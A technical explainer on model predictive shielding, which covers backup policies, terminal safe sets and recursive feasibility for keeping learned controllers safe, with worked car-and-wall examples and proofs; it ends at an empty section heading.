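# Backup policies and terminal safe sets in model predictive shielding

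## Why checking a few steps ahead is not enough

Model predictive shielding (MPS) is a method for keeping a machine safe when its controller, usually a trained neural network, cannot be fully verified. Before each action, a computer simulates that action, followed by a second, trusted controller taking over. The action goes through only if the trusted controller brings the simulated machine, without an accident, to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. Bastani (2019) named the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* and tested it on a cart that balances a pole. Most of the difficulty is in guaranteeing safety indefinitely from a simulation that covers only a few seconds.

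The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future actions, determines what happens next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. An action is whatever the controller can choose at each moment, such as an acceleration. A dynamics model is a rule that gives the next state from the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, which control engineers would call a feedback controller. In reinforcement learning, a program finds a policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that earn more reward. The resulting policy can perform very well on average, but Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that nothing in the procedure rules out unsafe actions, even after training has ended and even if training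 penalised them.

A shield sits between the learned policy and the machine. It lets an action pass if it can show that the action is safe, and otherwise replaces it with one from a trusted rule called the backup policy. The designer defines "safe" through a safety constraint, which is a condition on the state, such as "the car has not gone through the wall". A state is safe if it satisfies the constraint at that moment, regardless of what may follow. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is in a safe state because it has not hit anything, but it is about to crash and nothing can prevent it.

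### A car and a wall

A slower version of that car has numbers that a reader can follow by hand. The car is d metres from a wall and approaches it at v metres per second. Time advances in steps of one second, and at each step the controller picks an acceleration a between −2 and +2 m/s². The dynamics model is

v' = v + a

d' = d − v − a/2

where the primes mark the values one second later. The safety constraint is d ≥ 0. The learned policy likes to go fast. The backup policy brakes at −2 until the car stands still, then holds it there. Braking from 10 m/s, the car covers 9 metres in the first second, then 7, 5, 3 and 1, which makes 25. For any even speed the sum is v²/4.

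A shield could simulate the proposed action followed by two steps of full braking, and approve the action if every simulated state is safe. The car is 31 metres from the wall, travelling at 10 m/s, and the learned policy proposes +2.

| Moment | a | d (m) | v (m/s) | Metres needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 31 | 10 | 25 |
| After the proposed action | +2 | 20 | 12 | 36 |
| After one braking step | −2 | 9 | 10 | 25 |
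| After two braking steps | −2 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| After three (not simulated) | −2 | −7 | 6 | 9 |

The shield finds d ≥ 0 in every state it simulates and approves. Yet at 20 metres and 12 m/s the car needs 36 metres to stop, so the crash is certain from the moment the action takes effect. The simulation ended one second too early to reveal it. (Its last state has the bumper exactly at the wall, which may look like a technicality. Start the car a metre further back and the same thing happens with a metre to spare.)

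Extending the simulation to three braking steps would catch this case but miss others at higher speeds. In k seconds of full braking from speed v, the car covers kv − k² metres, but it needs v²/4 metres to stop, which is (v/2 − k)² metres more. So for any fixed k, there is a band of distances, (v/2 − k)² metres deep, where the simulation shows no collision but a crash is already certain. At 12 m/s with k = 2, the band runs from 20 metres to just under 36. It disappears only when k reaches v/2, the time the car needs to stop.

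The problem also shows up one second later, when the shield runs the same check at 20 metres and 12 m/s and no action passes. Even three steps of full braking end at d = −7. The check lacks recursive feasibility, the property that if some action passes the check now, taking it leads to a state where some action passes again, and so on forever.

### Where the simulation has to end

The remedy is to require that the simulation end in a terminal safe set, not just to simulate more steps. An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves while a given policy controls it. For example, the standstill states form an invariant set under braking, since a stationary car with its brakes on stays where it is. A known invariant set can serve as a terminal safe set if all its states are safe. For the car, this set contains all states with v = 0 and d ≥ 0. A state is recoverable if the backup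 policy takes the system from that state to the terminal safe set within the horizon (the number of steps the shield simulates) and passes only through safe states.

For the same proposal, the backup policy starts 20 metres from the wall at 12 m/s and needs six steps and 36 metres to stop the car. Under this rule, the shield rejects the action with a two-step horizon because the car is still doing 8 m/s when the simulation ends. With a six-step horizon, it rejects the action because the simulated car goes through the wall. A horizon that is too short now reduces performance instead of allowing a crash.

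With six steps, the shield brakes instead, which takes the car to 22 metres and 8 m/s, where it needs 16 metres to stop. Holding the speed would also have failed, because the car would then be at 21 metres and 10 m/s, with four metres less than it needs to stop.

Hobbs and colleagues put the condition in a formula. Write φ(t; x) for the state that the backup policy reaches after time t from state x, A for the safe states, B for the terminal safe set and T for the horizon. The check accepts the states

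{ x : φ(t; x) ∈ A for all t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) ∈ B }.

The condition on A is ordinary lookahead. The condition on B extends the guarantee past T, because from B the backup policy keeps the system safe indefinitely. Small invariant sets are much easier to find than large ones, and the simulation expands a small one into a larger region. However, a computer simulates only sampled moments, so in general a trajectory could leave the safe states between two samples and come back. The braking car cannot do this because it only moves towards the wall.

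The viability kernel contains all states from which at least one control strategy keeps the system safe forever. No shield can guarantee safety from a state outside it, however good its backup policy. For the car at even speeds, the kernel consists of the states with d ≥ v²/4. These are also exactly the recoverable states if the horizon is long enough, because no strategy is better than full braking in front of a wall. In other systems the two sets can differ. An aircraft heading for a mountain might climb or turn, and a backup policy that always climbs will fail from some states where turning would have worked.

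### A shield with lookahead alone

Researchers have built shields without a terminal set, and one of them gives a good idea of how well lookahead works by itself. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for Atari 2600 games, a standard testing ground for reinforcement learning. The properties ranged from not losing a life to not letting the gun overheat in the game Assault. They tested agents from five well-known training methods and found that every agent violated 24 of the properties, while only 4 properties held for all the agents.

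Their shield has an unusually good dynamics model, the game emulator itself. Before each move, it runs the emulator H steps ahead and forbids any action that does not begin at least one safe path of that length. It then takes the remaining action that the agent ranks highest. With H = 5 and no retraining, both shielded agents fully satisfied the "shallow" properties, those where a safe way out still existed at most ten frames before the violation. Overheating is a typical example, since the agent can prevent it by not firing, even in the last frame.

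One of the two agents violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and the other violated 21. In Bowling, a bad throw makes the ball miss all the pins hundreds of frames later, which is too far ahead for the search to reach. Searching H steps ahead with n available actions can mean trying up to n^H paths. The console accepts 18 actions, so a five-step search could involve up to nearly 1.9 million paths. The shield usually tries far fewer, since it first follows the agent's own choices and explores others only if those lead to a violation.

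The shield guarantees "bounded safety", meaning that the policy picks an action that starts a safe path of length H whenever such a path exists. When none exists, the shield returns control to the original agent, and bounded safety still holds because its definition only covers cases where there is a safe path. This happens with the car at 20 metres and 12 m/s, which hits the wall even though bounded safety holds at every step.

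A follow-up, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), replaces the emulator with a learned model of the game and trains a backup policy to keep expected costs low. It uses safety critics, which are learned estimates of future cost, to extend the lookahead beyond the simulated steps with little extra computation. However, its guarantee is about the probability of predicting a violation accurately, not about whether the simulation ends in a set the system never leaves.

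### Two older sources of the remedy

Control engineers found the remedy decades before the Atari shield, while working on two unrelated problems, one of which was upgrading software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described the Simplex architecture, which lets the operators of a factory or a radar replace control software while it runs, without having to trust the new version. A safety controller can run alongside the new software and take over if it malfunctions. For a demonstration, they invited audience members to put arbitrary bugs into the program that balanced an inverted pendulum. The changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

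Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, sums up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The airliner's normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have more than 25 years of service. The normal controller may take any action that keeps the aircraft within the recoverable states, which are those the secondary controller can stabilise. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common rule for when to switch controllers. The system switches as soon as it leaves a smaller set, made by shrinking the set of recoverable states by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts.

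The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which had been in service for less than two years, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

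The other source is model predictive control, in which a computer works out the best plan over a finite horizon, carries out the first part, and then plans again from the new state. Researchers there wanted stability, meaning that the system settles at its target. A finite horizon caused much the same trouble as in the car, because the best plan for the next few seconds can leave the system badly placed afterwards. *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability* (Chen and Allgöwer, 1998) reviews earlier solutions. In 1990 Mayne and Michalska, following work such as Keerthi and Gilbert's in 1988, required every plan to end exactly at the target. For a nonlinear system, a computer would need infinitely many iterations to satisfy that condition exactly, so in 1993 Michalska and Mayne relaxed it to a terminal region around the target, inside which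 a simple linear controller takes over. Chen and Allgöwer chose a region that is invariant under such a controller, but their scheme never switches to the controller and instead uses it to prove that every plan has a continuation.

MPS combines ideas from both lines of work. Like Simplex, it switches to a trusted policy, and like predictive control, it simulates a finite number of steps and requires the final state to meet a condition. The predictive safety filter is closer to predictive control because it searches for a new recovery plan at every step.

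### Why not work out the answer for every state in advance

A designer might instead compute the recoverable states once, before the machine runs. For the car this is easy, since the condition d ≥ v²/4 identifies them without any simulation. For finite models, Koenighofer and colleagues describe a general procedure. It first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then marks every state from which the environment can force a move into a dangerous state, whatever the agent does, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The agent can stay safe forever from the remaining states, and the shield permits only actions that keep it within them.

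The work grows linearly with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. At 100 values per coordinate, the car has 10,000 states. A quadcopter, with three coordinates each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, has 10²⁴. Koenighofer and colleagues say state-of-the-art methods can handle billions of states, and at this resolution a system passes a billion states at its fifth coordinate. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) report the same exponential growth for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for continuous systems that computes close to the largest possible safe set on a grid over the state space.

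Designers can sometimes shrink the model by dropping features that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. But a robot that must handle unfamiliar places also needs the obstacles in its state, as Bastani notes, and each obstacle adds coordinates. Some methods need less computation because they find an invariant set that is not necessarily the largest, but in high dimensions that set may be far smaller than the largest one. The shield then forbids many actions that would have been safe, a fault known as conservatism.

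MPS avoids most of this by checking, at run time, only whether the one state that the proposed action leads to is recoverable. This takes a single simulation of at most N steps. The running time is proportional to N, and Bastani, Li and Xu (2021) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* that the number of coordinates affects it only through the time needed to evaluate the policies. If an obstacle turns up somewhere new, the next simulation includes it, so the designer has no large set to recompute. The designer still has to supply a terminal safe set beforehand, but for a car this can be as simple as the states in which the car is stationary.

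## The run-time check and why its guarantee lasts

MPS tests only one state per step, but its guarantee covers every state the machine will visit. This follows from a short proof by induction, because each successful check also supplies a recovery that the shield can use one step later if the next proposal fails.

### The algorithm

Write x for the current state, f(x, u) for the state that the dynamics model predicts after action u, and N for the horizon. At every step, the shield in Bastani's algorithm does the following:

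1. Take the action u that the learned policy proposes at x, and compute the next state x' = f(x, u).
2. Test x'. If it lies in the terminal safe set, the answer is yes. If it is unsafe, the answer is no.
3. If neither holds, simulate one step of the backup policy and test the resulting state in the same way. Continue for up to N backup steps. If the simulation has still not reached the terminal safe set, the answer is no.
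4. After a yes, apply u. After a no, apply the action that the backup policy gives at x.

The machine then moves, the shield reads the new state, and the procedure starts again. The backup action in the last step is the one for the current state x, not the simulated state x'. The shield applies this action without simulating it first, which the proof justifies.

Here, N counts steps of the backup policy. Bastani's loop tests N states, starting with x', so it allows at most N − 1 backup steps. The difference only matters when comparing values of N.

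### The car under the shield

Suppose the learned policy proposes +2 every second, whatever the state. The backup policy and the terminal safe set are the same as before, and N is 6. The car starts 40 metres from the wall at 8 m/s, or (40, 8) for short.

Accelerating would take it to (31, 10), where it needs 25 metres to stop and has 31, so the shield accepts. The earlier example began in this same state, and as it showed, the shield rejects the next proposal and brakes.

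| State (d, v) | State after +2 | Metres needed to stop from there | Action applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 8) | (31, 10) | 25 | +2 |
| (31, 10) | (20, 12) | 36 | −2 |
| (22, 8) | (13, 10) | 25 | −2 |
| (15, 6) | (8, 8) | 16 | −2 |
| (10, 4) | (5, 6) | 9 | −2 |
| (7, 2) | (4, 4) | 4 | +2 |
| (4, 4) | (−1, 6) | 9 | −2 |
| (1, 2) | (−2, 4) | 4 | −2 |
| (0, 0) | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0 |

The car ends up stopped with its bumper at the wall, while the learned policy keeps proposing +2. (A real designer would set the limit short of the wall.) At (7, 2) the shield accepts an acceleration again, although the car has not yet stopped. The algorithm does not require the machine to finish a recovery once it has begun.

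The pattern in the table comes from the margin d − v²/4, the distance left over after a full stop. In the dynamics model, braking at a = −2 leaves the margin unchanged, while accelerating at +2 from speed v reduces it by 2v + 2. The first acceleration uses 18 of the initial 24 metres. The remaining 6 metres are enough for another acceleration only once the speed has fallen to 2 m/s, which takes four seconds of braking.

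The shield can also choose only between the proposed action and the backup action. At (31, 10), gentle braking at −1 would have been safe, because it leads to 21.5 metres and 9 m/s, from where the car needs 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 + 0.5 = 20.5 metres to stop. MPS applies the backup action of −2 instead. The predictive safety filter uses optimisation to search for intermediate actions like this one, and Schoellig and colleagues describe MPS as a variant of that filter that replaces the optimisation with a simulation.

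### The proof

Let R be the set of recoverable states. We claim that if the system is in R now, it will be in R one step later, whichever action the shield applies. Suppose x_t, the state at time t, is in R.

If the shield accepts the proposed action u, its simulation has shown that x' = f(x_t, u) is recoverable. Because the model is exact, the machine arrives at x', so the next state is in R.

If the shield rejects u, it applies the backup policy. Since x_t is in R, the backup policy has a run of states y_0, y_1, …, y_m that starts at y_0 = x_t, contains only safe states, and ends in the terminal safe set after m ≤ N steps. There are two possibilities:

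- When m is at least 1, the machine moves to y_1, provided that the model is exact and the backup policy acts as it did in the simulation. The rest of the same run leads from y_1 to the terminal safe set in m − 1 steps, so y_1 is in R.
- When m is 0, x_t is already in the terminal safe set. That set is invariant under the backup policy, so the next state is in it as well, and hence in R.

A system that starts in R therefore stays in R. Every recoverable state is safe because it begins a run of only safe states. The system is thus always safe, and R has the recursive feasibility that plain lookahead lacked.

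The rejected case shows why the shield does not need to simulate the backup action before using it. When the car brakes at (31, 10), it takes the first step of a recovery that the shield simulated one second earlier, when deciding whether the car could go there. Each braking step shortens the remaining recovery, and once the car reaches the terminal safe set, it can stay there because the set is invariant.

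Bastani's paper makes a slightly weaker assumption about the terminal set, that every run of the backup policy starting there is safe. A run could then leave the set and remain safe, but reach a state that the N-step check does not count as recoverable. The published proof covers this case only with the word "clearly". The theorem still holds after a small change to the proof. The induction should instead show that the backup policy would keep the system safe forever from the current state. Each accepted action leads to a state with this property, and each backup step preserves it.

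### What goes wrong without each assumption

A recoverable start is the easiest assumption to check. If the shield is switched on at (20, 12), it correctly rejects every proposal and brakes fully, but the car still hits the wall. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), who present *MAMPS*, a version of the method for several robots, note in a footnote that no general guarantee is possible from arbitrary starting states without using particular facts about the system. Bastani assumes a start inside the terminal safe set, which for the car means standing still. The proof needs only a recoverable start, so the car could also start at (40, 8).

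Invariance of the terminal set is easier to get wrong, because a set can contain only safe states without being invariant. Suppose the backup policy brakes only down to 2 m/s and then holds that speed, and the designer takes "no faster than 2 m/s and not through the wall" as the terminal set. All its states are safe. From a standstill two metres from the wall, the learned policy proposes +2, which leads to (1, 2). That state is in the set, so the shield approves the proposal at once. At the next step the shield rejects the proposal and hands over to the backup policy, which continues at 2 m/s, and a second later the car is one metre through the wall. Constructing an invariant set is a problem for nearly every machine that cannot stop and stay stopped.

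In both cases, the proof assumes that the model is exact. Suppose the brakes have worn and deliver only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. The shield still sends the car to (31, 10), where its model predicts that the car can stop with 6 metres to spare. The car actually needs more than 33 metres to stop, and five seconds later it is past the wall and still moving at 2.5 m/s. Reading the true state every second does not help, since the shield is already braking as hard as it can. A sensor that overstates the distance by seven metres would be just as dangerous, which is why Bastani assumes accurate perception as well as known dynamics. If the dynamics are random, simulations from the same state can end differently. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) points out that a single successful run then no longer proves that a state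 is recoverable.

The fourth assumption, that the backup policy behaves in use as it did in the simulation, can fail even with a perfect model. For example, a backup policy might use a timer to sound a warning for one second while the car coasts, and then brake fully. From (40, 8) this works, because the car coasts to (32, 8) and then needs 16 metres to stop. The proposal +2 would lead to (31, 10), and coasting from there to (21, 10) would leave too little room to stop, so the shield rejects it and starts the backup policy. The car coasts to (32, 8), where the shield rejects another +2 and calls the backup policy again. If each call resets the timer, the car coasts on to (24, 8), (16, 8) and (8, 8), and hits the wall at 8 m/s without ever braking, even though the shield rejected every proposal.

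The remedy is to treat the backup policy's memory as part of the state, so that a recovery continues where it left off. Li and Bastani's backup controller stores a target resting point, the invariant set around it, a planned path, and a count of the steps taken. During a recovery, their shield keeps the existing plan as long as it passes the check, and makes a new one only when it fails.

Another way is to store the actions themselves. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues have the backup controller produce a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed action. If the sequence passes the check, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, the machine carries out the next command of the old sequence, and after the last command it repeats that command forever. At (40, 8) the stored sequence would be one acceleration,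 five seconds of braking and then zero. Their safety theorem requires only a sound check and a first stored sequence that is permanently safe, and it assumes nothing about what either controller outputs. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a separate school of thought, in which nobody has to verify the backup controller in advance.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) proves a similar result for a shield that finds its recoveries by random sampling. After an override, the shield drops the command it just used from its tested sequence and adds one at the end that keeps the system in the invariant set. The guarantee requires that the shield accept the first proposal, because otherwise it has no tested sequence to fall back on.

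Timing is part of the same assumption. If the check at (40, 8) takes a second, the car coasts to (32, 8) before the check finishes. The approved acceleration then leads to (23, 10) instead of (31, 10), and the car needs 25 metres to stop. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) studies this delay in another kind of safety filter, which limits how fast a numerical safety margin may shrink. Its method requires extra margin in proportion to the delay and starts each computation early enough that the previous action stays safe until the new one takes effect. In MPS, the corresponding change would be to start each simulation with the delay, during which the old action still applies.

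### Why the learned policy can be anything

The proof uses the learned policy only as the source of u. The guarantee holds whether or not u is sensible, because the shield applies u only after finding that it leads to a recoverable state. In the car example, the car stays safe even though the policy accelerates towards a wall whenever it is in control. The guarantee also covers a neural network halfway through training, which can therefore learn by trial and error without causing accidents. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards.

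If the policy chooses its actions at random, the machine must carry out the same action that the shield checked. A program that called the policy twice at (31, 10) might check −1 and then apply +2. Banerjee and colleagues avoid this by drawing the action once and storing it. The learned policy must also be unable to disrupt the shield. Mehmood and colleagues mention controllers that enter an infinite loop or crash a shared operating system, and suggest a time limit and separate hardware.

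The proof also holds when the check wrongly rejects a safe proposal, because in the rejected case it uses the fact that the present state is recoverable, not that the proposal was bad. Such an error reduces performance, but wrongly accepting an unsafe proposal can cause a crash. This is why Bastani can let the check return "no" whenever it runs out of time, as long as the time limit leaves long enough to compute and apply the backup action.

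A shield that rejects every proposed action is perfectly safe, as Mehmood and colleagues point out. They add a second theorem, which states that the untrusted controller keeps control at every step if every action it proposes leaves some permanently safe continuation, the backup controller always finds one, and the check accepts every sequence that is in fact safe.

In the extreme case, the shield overrides the learned policy at every step. Goodall (2026) observed this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* when testing a related shield, which learns its dynamics model from data, on a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward. The robot never fell and collected the full 1,000 points for staying up. Goodall attributes the constant overriding to the backup controller and the size of the invariant set, both of which the safety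 theorem takes as given.

### What the horizon costs

The proof holds for any fixed N, so a short horizon only restricts what the machine can do. With N = 3, the shield accepts an action only if the car can stop within three braking steps afterwards, so its speed after that action can be at most 6 m/s. The backup policy never raises the speed, so a car that starts at 6 m/s or less never exceeds that limit, even if the wall is ten kilometres away. If the learned policy always proposed +2, the car would alternate between 4 and 6 m/s and average 5 m/s.

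In general the limit is 2N metres per second, so driving at 30 m/s, an ordinary motorway speed, requires a horizon of 15 steps. Park and colleagues state the rule that for any shield that relies on braking, the horizon must exceed the stopping time under maximum braking. In the car example a horizon equal to the stopping time is enough, because the last simulated state is already a standstill. Lengthening the horizon eventually stops helping. Within 40 metres of the wall, no speed above about 12.6 m/s is recoverable, so steps beyond the seventh change nothing. Goodall likewise reports that beyond some point a larger N has no significant effect on the shield.

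The computing time grows at most in proportion to N, since the check ends early if the simulated machine reaches the terminal safe set or an unsafe state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for MPS in two simulations. For a robot in a hallway, with 12 seconds of simulated recovery, the computation took an average of 1.31 of the 100 milliseconds between decisions. For a car on a highway, with a state of eight numbers and 3 seconds of simulated recovery, it took 2.64 of the 50 milliseconds between decisions.

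The shield needs no computation over all states because the induction involves only states the machine visits. Kim and colleagues describe the certificate as local to the trajectory that the shield has checked. The backup policy can therefore fail from most of the state space without weakening the guarantee. Full braking, for example, fails from every state with d < v²/4.

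## Finding a terminal safe set

The proof assumes a terminal safe set, so the designer has to supply one and show that the backup policy keeps the system inside it. This takes one line of argument for a parked car but can take days of computing for a robot arm.

Hobbs and colleagues stress that invariance is a property of a set and a policy together. A set is control invariant if at least one policy keeps the system inside it, but the shield needs its own backup policy to do so. For the car, the states with d ≥ v²/4 are control invariant, but a backup policy that brakes at −1 instead of −2 can leave them.

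### Standing still or flying in circles

The easiest terminal sets to find consist of equilibria. A state x is an equilibrium if some action u keeps the system there, so that x = f(x, u). The safe equilibria, together with a policy that applies the matching u, form an invariant set by definition. Bastani's examples include a walking robot standing upright, a hovering quadcopter and a swimming robot treading water. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) also uses hovering, with a controller that makes the drone stop and stay in place.

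Such a set requires no computation, but the designer should check whether the model leaves out anything that would make it unsafe. Hovering drains a drone's battery, so it is safe indefinitely only in a model that ignores the battery, whereas a drone that has landed can stay where it is. A car parked in a traffic lane won't hit a wall, but another car could hit it. A later section covers this problem.

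According to *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (2022), these terminal sets are tiny, but their size has almost no effect on performance because the simulation expands them. This holds only if the horizon is long enough. With a horizon of zero, the machine can never leave the terminal set, and the cart hardly moved when Bastani tested this case.

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but it can repeat a motion. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) proves that a periodic path is safe forever if one period is collision-free. The paper uses level circles because they simplify the collision check, but such circles do not fit everywhere in the mountains. *Autonomous Active Mapping in Steep Alpine Environments with Fixed-wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) maps the positions where an aircraft can circle while keeping within its distance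 limits from the terrain. Elsewhere the aircraft can fly through but cannot circle within those limits, so a shield would need a horizon long enough to reach the next valid circle.

van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, prove invariance for a simulated aircraft that must not cross a straight boundary. At 200 m/s and a bank angle of 45 degrees, it turns in a circle with a radius of about 4.1 km and completes a lap in just over two minutes. The terminal set contains the states in which the aircraft is already flying such a circle at the right altitude, with the centre at least one radius plus a margin from the boundary. In these states the bank angle, pitch, altitude, roll rate and load factor all stay constant and the centre does not move, so the aircraft never gets closer to the boundary than the margin.

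However, five of the eight numbers in the state must have exact values for the aircraft to be in this set, and a simulated aircraft that settles into a turn only approaches those values. van Wijk and colleagues therefore suggest allowing a tolerance around each value, but they do not prove that the wider set is invariant. In fact, an aircraft at the upper altitude limit with its nose slightly raised is in the wider set and immediately climbs out of it. This may be harmless if the aircraft soon returns and the margin covers the detour, but the designer would have to show both.

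*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which describes a safety filter for an F-16, uses a different set, consisting of the states in which the aircraft has completed a 180-degree turn. This set suits a single straight boundary because the aircraft can then fly away from the boundary indefinitely. In an enclosed airspace, the aircraft would eventually reach the other side.

### A region around an unstable equilibrium

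A cart-pole system is in equilibrium when it is motionless and the pole is exactly upright, but the slightest disturbance tips the pole over. A simulated recovery would also almost never end in exactly that state. The designer therefore needs a region around the equilibrium and a controller that keeps the system inside it.

Close to an equilibrium, a linear model approximates the dynamics well. If x and u now stand for deviations from the equilibrium values, the next deviation is roughly Ax + Bu, where the matrices A and B contain the partial derivatives of f. For a linear model, a computer can efficiently find the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which is the policy u = Kx that minimises the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all future steps. The designer chooses Q and R to weight the penalties on deviation and control effort. The same computation gives a matrix P for which V(x) = xᵀPx is the total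 penalty from x onward. In the linear model, V falls at each step by the penalty for that step.

Under the true dynamics, V also falls near the equilibrium, but it may rise further out, where the linear model is less accurate. The states with V(x) ≤ ε form an ellipsoid. If V does not increase in one step from any of them, the next state also satisfies V ≤ ε, so the ellipsoid is invariant. The task is to find the largest ε for which this holds and the ellipsoid contains only safe states.

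Suppose a system's state is a single number x, and with the feedback on, the next state is 0.5x + x³. Take V(x) = x². V does not increase as long as 0.5 + x² ≤ 1, so the largest level is ε = 0.5, which allows x between about −0.71 and 0.71. From x = 0.8, the system would move outwards to 0.912.

With four or more numbers in the state, the designer can no longer read off the answer and must prove an inequality at infinitely many points. Bastani does this with a sum-of-squares program. It looks for a polynomial λ(x) that is never negative and satisfies, for all x,

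V(x) − V(f(x, Kx)) + λ(x)(V(x) − ε) ≥ 0.

Inside the ellipsoid, V(x) − ε is zero or negative, so the λ term cannot raise the left-hand side, and the inequality can hold only if V does not increase. Outside, V may increase because the λ term can offset the increase. In the one-number example with ε = 0.5, λ(x) = x⁴ + 1.5x² makes the left-hand side zero. A similar inequality for each safety limit ensures that the ellipsoid contains only safe states.

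Checking that a polynomial is never negative is intractable in general, so the program instead requires each polynomial to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which cannot be negative. For a fixed ε, a computer can search for such polynomials with semidefinite programming, a standard form of convex optimisation, and the designer can raise ε until the search fails. Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the ellipsoid may be smaller than necessary, but it is never too large.

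The method requires polynomial dynamics, but the dynamics of the cart and pole contain sines and cosines. Bastani replaces them with a degree-5 Taylor approximation and says that this loses the theoretical guarantee but is accurate enough for safety in practice. That seems reasonable here, since the approximation of the sine is off by less than a billionth at the largest permitted pole angle, 0.15 radians. To restore the guarantee, the designer would have to bound the error and show that the region remains safe despite it.

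### A ball that allows for errors and disturbances

In statistical MPS, a later version for systems with random disturbances, Bastani and colleagues include such a bound. They use only the linear approximation and look for a ball of radius r around the equilibrium that the system cannot leave. Three quantities determine the next deviation:

- The feedback shrinks every deviation at least by a factor α < 1, so from inside the ball it gives a deviation of at most αr.
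- By Taylor's theorem, the linearisation error in the ball is at most cr², where c depends on how quickly the derivatives of the dynamics can change.
- The disturbance adds at most Lw, where w is its largest size and L limits how much the dynamics amplify it.

The next deviation is therefore at most αr + cr² + Lw. The system stays in the ball if this is no more than r, which means

Lw + cr² ≤ (1 − α)r.

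The right-hand side is how far the feedback pulls the state inwards from the edge, and the left-hand side is how far the linearisation error and the disturbance can push it outwards. With α = 0.8, c = 2 and Lw = 0.004, the condition becomes 2r² − 0.2r + 0.004 ≤ 0, which holds for r between about 0.028 and 0.072. The disturbance can push the state out of a smaller ball, and the linearisation error is too big in a larger one. The designer takes the largest r in this range for which the ball contains only safe states.

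As the disturbance grows, the two limits on r move closer together. They meet at r = 0.05 when Lw reaches 0.005 (in general, when Lw reaches (1 − α)²/4c), and beyond that no ball satisfies the condition. The paper's formula for choosing r leaves this condition out, so an implementation should check the inequality directly. The bound also becomes stricter in higher dimensions, because c grows with the number of coordinates to the power 1.5. All else being equal, going from 4 coordinates to 12 reduces the tolerable disturbance by a factor of about five.

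*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) calls a ball that passes this test robustly positive invariant, meaning that a system starting anywhere in the ball stays in it under any disturbance within the bound.

The requirement α < 1 is stricter than stability, because even a stable feedback loop can let some deviations grow before they die away. Bastani and colleagues note that changing coordinates can solve this, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid in the original coordinates. A braked car, which they give as a practical example that meets the requirement, does not meet it in a standard car model. Steering has no effect at zero speed, so in the linear model no feedback can correct a heading error, and α cannot be less than 1 in any coordinates. For a car, the standstill states themselves are the better terminal set, as long as the brakes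 hold against any disturbance.

### When the target keeps changing

A cart can balance its pole anywhere on its track, so the designer wants a safe region around every position. The dynamics are the same everywhere on the track, so the designer can compute one ellipsoid and shift it to each position. Bastani takes the union of these regions as the terminal safe set. The controller always aims at the equilibrium nearest to the current state, and a theorem in the paper states that the union is then invariant.

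The proof assumes that the state always lies in the region of its nearest equilibrium, but this can stop being true from one step to the next. For example, a robot might move on a rail with stopping points at 0 and 10 metres and a pit between 12 and 14 metres. Its controller overshoots, so each step takes the robot to the other side of its target, at 80% of its previous distance from the target. The region around 0 extends 8 metres in each direction, and the region around 10 extends 1 metre. Each region is invariant under its own controller, and neither touches the pit.

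The robot starts at −7 metres, where the nearest stopping point is 0, and it is inside that point's region. One step takes it to 5.6 metres. The nearest stopping point is now 10, but the robot is far outside that point's region. The controller switches its target to 10 and sends the robot to 13.52 metres, into the pit. If the controller had kept aiming at 0, the robot would have moved to −4.48 metres and stayed safe.

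So the theorem does not hold in general. In Bastani's cart-pole experiment, the target was always the cart's current position, so it moved at every step. All the shielded runs were safe, but this proof does not explain why.

One simple repair, used by Li and Bastani, is to store the target when a recovery begins and keep it. Another, used by Bastani and colleagues, is to let the target change but have the controller choose the nearest equilibrium whose region contains the current state. The next state then lies in the region of the chosen equilibrium, so at least one valid choice always remains. For the robot at 5.6 metres, the only valid choice is 0.

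### Computing the largest set

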